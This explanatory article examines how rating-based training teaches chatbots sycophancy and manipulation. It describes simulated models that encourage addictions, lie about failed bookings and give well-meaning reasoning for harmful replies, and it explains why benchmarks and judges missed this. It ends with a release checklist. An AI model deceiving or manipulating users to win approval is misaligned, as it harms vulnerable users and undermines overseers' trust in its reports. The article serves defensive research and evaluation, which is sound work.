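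In the therapy and politics settings, the judge recognized most of the harmful conversations, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained. This is probably because users gave the highest ratings to the most encouraging replies that the judge accepted, so each round pushed the model further in that direction. Filtering each conversation separately doesn't prevent this, so engineers also need to measure whether the accepted conversations become more encouraging from one round to the next.

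### Why standard sycophancy tests missed the change

Williams and colleagues ran two public sycophancy tests and a toxic-language test on their trained models. The first sycophancy test has 1,070 quiz questions, given with and without a hint such as the user's own wrong answer, and measures how much the hint changes the model's accuracy. In the second, the model gives feedback on arguments, poems and maths solutions, and the test measures whether the feedback is more positive when the user says they like or wrote the piece.

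Training often had no noticeable effect on test scores, even when every simulated user rewarded harmful replies. When only 2% of therapy users rewarded them, the trained model scored the same as the original. The tests contain no users with an addiction and no failed bookings, so they rarely prompt the behaviour that training rewarded.

The behaviour carried over from the training conversations to new topics in the same setting, and sometimes to different settings. For example, a model trained only on the advice conversations also lied about bookings. The tests seem to have missed the problem because their prompts were too unlike the conversations users rated, so a better test would use new conversations that resemble those.

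A language model can judge the replies to such conversations, but it will overlook the same things the filter does. In this study, it could identify open encouragement in the therapy and politics settings but often missed subtle steering in the other two.

The team also let a trained therapy model write out its reasoning before it answered. The model nearly always justified harmful replies by appealing to the user's well-being, sometimes misreading the user's situation to do so. A reviewer who relied on this reasoning might conclude that the model meant well.

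The quiz questions give the model only one chance to agree, so tests of longer conversations may also help. *SPINE* (2026), for example, measures sycophancy when the user keeps pressuring the model over several turns.

### How realistic the simulated users were

The simulation makes manipulation easier to learn than in a real product. The booking tool always failed, and users who took harmful advice had a good experience soon afterwards. Every conversation received a rating, whereas real users rate very few replies. User approval was the only reward, though some runs also included safety data. A provider would normally have separate rewards for helpfulness and safety, although the GPT-4o update suggests that those rewards can lose too much influence.

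Williams and colleagues acknowledge that they can't estimate how common such behaviour would be with real users. Testing it directly would mean deploying a chatbot that might encourage people's addictions. They argue that the result matters if even a small minority of real users would reward harmful answers, and the experiment with 2% of users supports this.

The team found the effect in three Gemma 2 models, the largest with 27 billion parameters, and in early experiments with fine-tuning on only the best-rated conversations, so it doesn't depend on one model or on KTO. They also cite a concurrent study by Wen and colleagues, in which training on human feedback led models to mislead real people about whether their answers were correct.

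Evidence from ordinary users is less direct. People gave more thumbs up to conversations with Claude that could distort their beliefs or actions, and human shoppers rated misleading advice as highly as good advice until they learned the outcome. Some real ratings could therefore reward manipulation. It remains uncertain whether a model would learn to manipulate users when ratings are rare and other rewards discourage it.

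### Checking the reward before training

A team can look for some of these problems before it trains the policy. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that optimization increases sycophancy when sycophantic replies are overrepresented among the starting model's high-reward replies. The team can measure this overrepresentation by sampling many replies to each prompt from the starting model, scoring them with the reward, and asking judges which are sycophantic.

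The equation behind DPO gives a way to estimate the size of the effect. For the best policy with reward r and a KL penalty of weight β, training multiplies the odds of a sycophantic reply by

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[e^{r/\beta}\mid \text{sycophantic}\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[e^{r/\beta}\mid \text{not sycophantic}\big]}$$

where both averages are over the reference model's replies to the same prompt. Suppose 10% of the replies are sycophantic, and the reward for each of them is 0.2 higher than for the others. With β = 0.1, the odds increase by a factor of e², or about 7.4, and the share of sycophantic replies grows from 10% to 45%.

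Engineers should run this check on the total reward, using the weights they plan to train with. A ratings model may score flattery highly without causing harm if the other rewards outweigh it. Changes that look fine separately can also cause harm when combined, as the GPT-4o update showed.

The check needs a large sample when β is small, because a few replies with very high rewards then dominate the averages. It also can't detect a trick that the starting model never uses, so the team must test the trained model too.

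Testing after each stage of training helps identify the cause of a harm. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measured several kinds of sycophancy throughout the training of SmolLM3, an open model with three billion parameters. On open-ended questions, the model's score for validating the user was already 80.9 after supervised fine-tuning and fell to 75.6 after preference training. On another set of prompts, its score for accepting the user's framing rose from 73.7 to 82.2 between the same two stages. A team that tested only the finished model might have blamed preference training for both. The results show that sycophancy can have more than one source, but they don't show what a thumbs reward would do, because the preferences didn't come from rating clicks.

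### A release checklist

Each of these checks tests for one of the failures above. The team should set the passing scores before it sees the results, because a good A/B test result makes it tempting to explain away a bad score on another check.

1. Measure something that doesn't depend on clicks. OpenAI's A/B test partly measured what the update had been trained to increase. People with access to the facts could check a random sample of answers from the old and new versions, without knowing which version wrote them. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in wrong answers from 10% to 12%, they would need about 3,800 answers from each version. For code, automated tests can do this much more cheaply.

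2. Break down the results by user group. The simulated therapist harmed 2% of users while its average rating improved. Testers can give the model the same request with different user profiles and compare the answers. If they find no harmful replies in 300 conversations with one kind of user, they can be 95% confident that the rate for that group is below about 1%. The experiment with favourite colours shows that nobody can list every relevant group in advance, so reviewers should also read the conversations in which the predicted rating rose most compared with the old version. If training has taught the model to exploit some users, those conversations are a good place to look.

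3. Compare reward models trained on different data. For version 12, Meta's two win rates were 27 points apart. A team can calculate the same gap for its earlier releases to learn what is normal, and investigate before the A/B test if a new version falls outside that range. Comparing the new version with a much older one as well would reveal slow changes that each individual update is too small to show.

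4. Test for sycophancy on conversations like those that users rated. OpenAI had no such test in its release process in April 2025, and the public tests missed the harmful behaviour in the simulation. The test should include personal decisions, failed tasks and conversations of several turns. If a sycophancy grader also supplies a training reward, as at OpenAI, other judges should score at least part of the test.

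5. Let testers block the release. OpenAI's testers noticed that something was wrong, but the company overruled them because users liked the model. A named group of testers should have to approve each launch, and a concern such as "it feels off" should be enough to delay it while the team looks for the cause. Testers will sometimes hold up a good model for a few days. When OpenAI released the April update, 500 million people were using ChatGPT every week.
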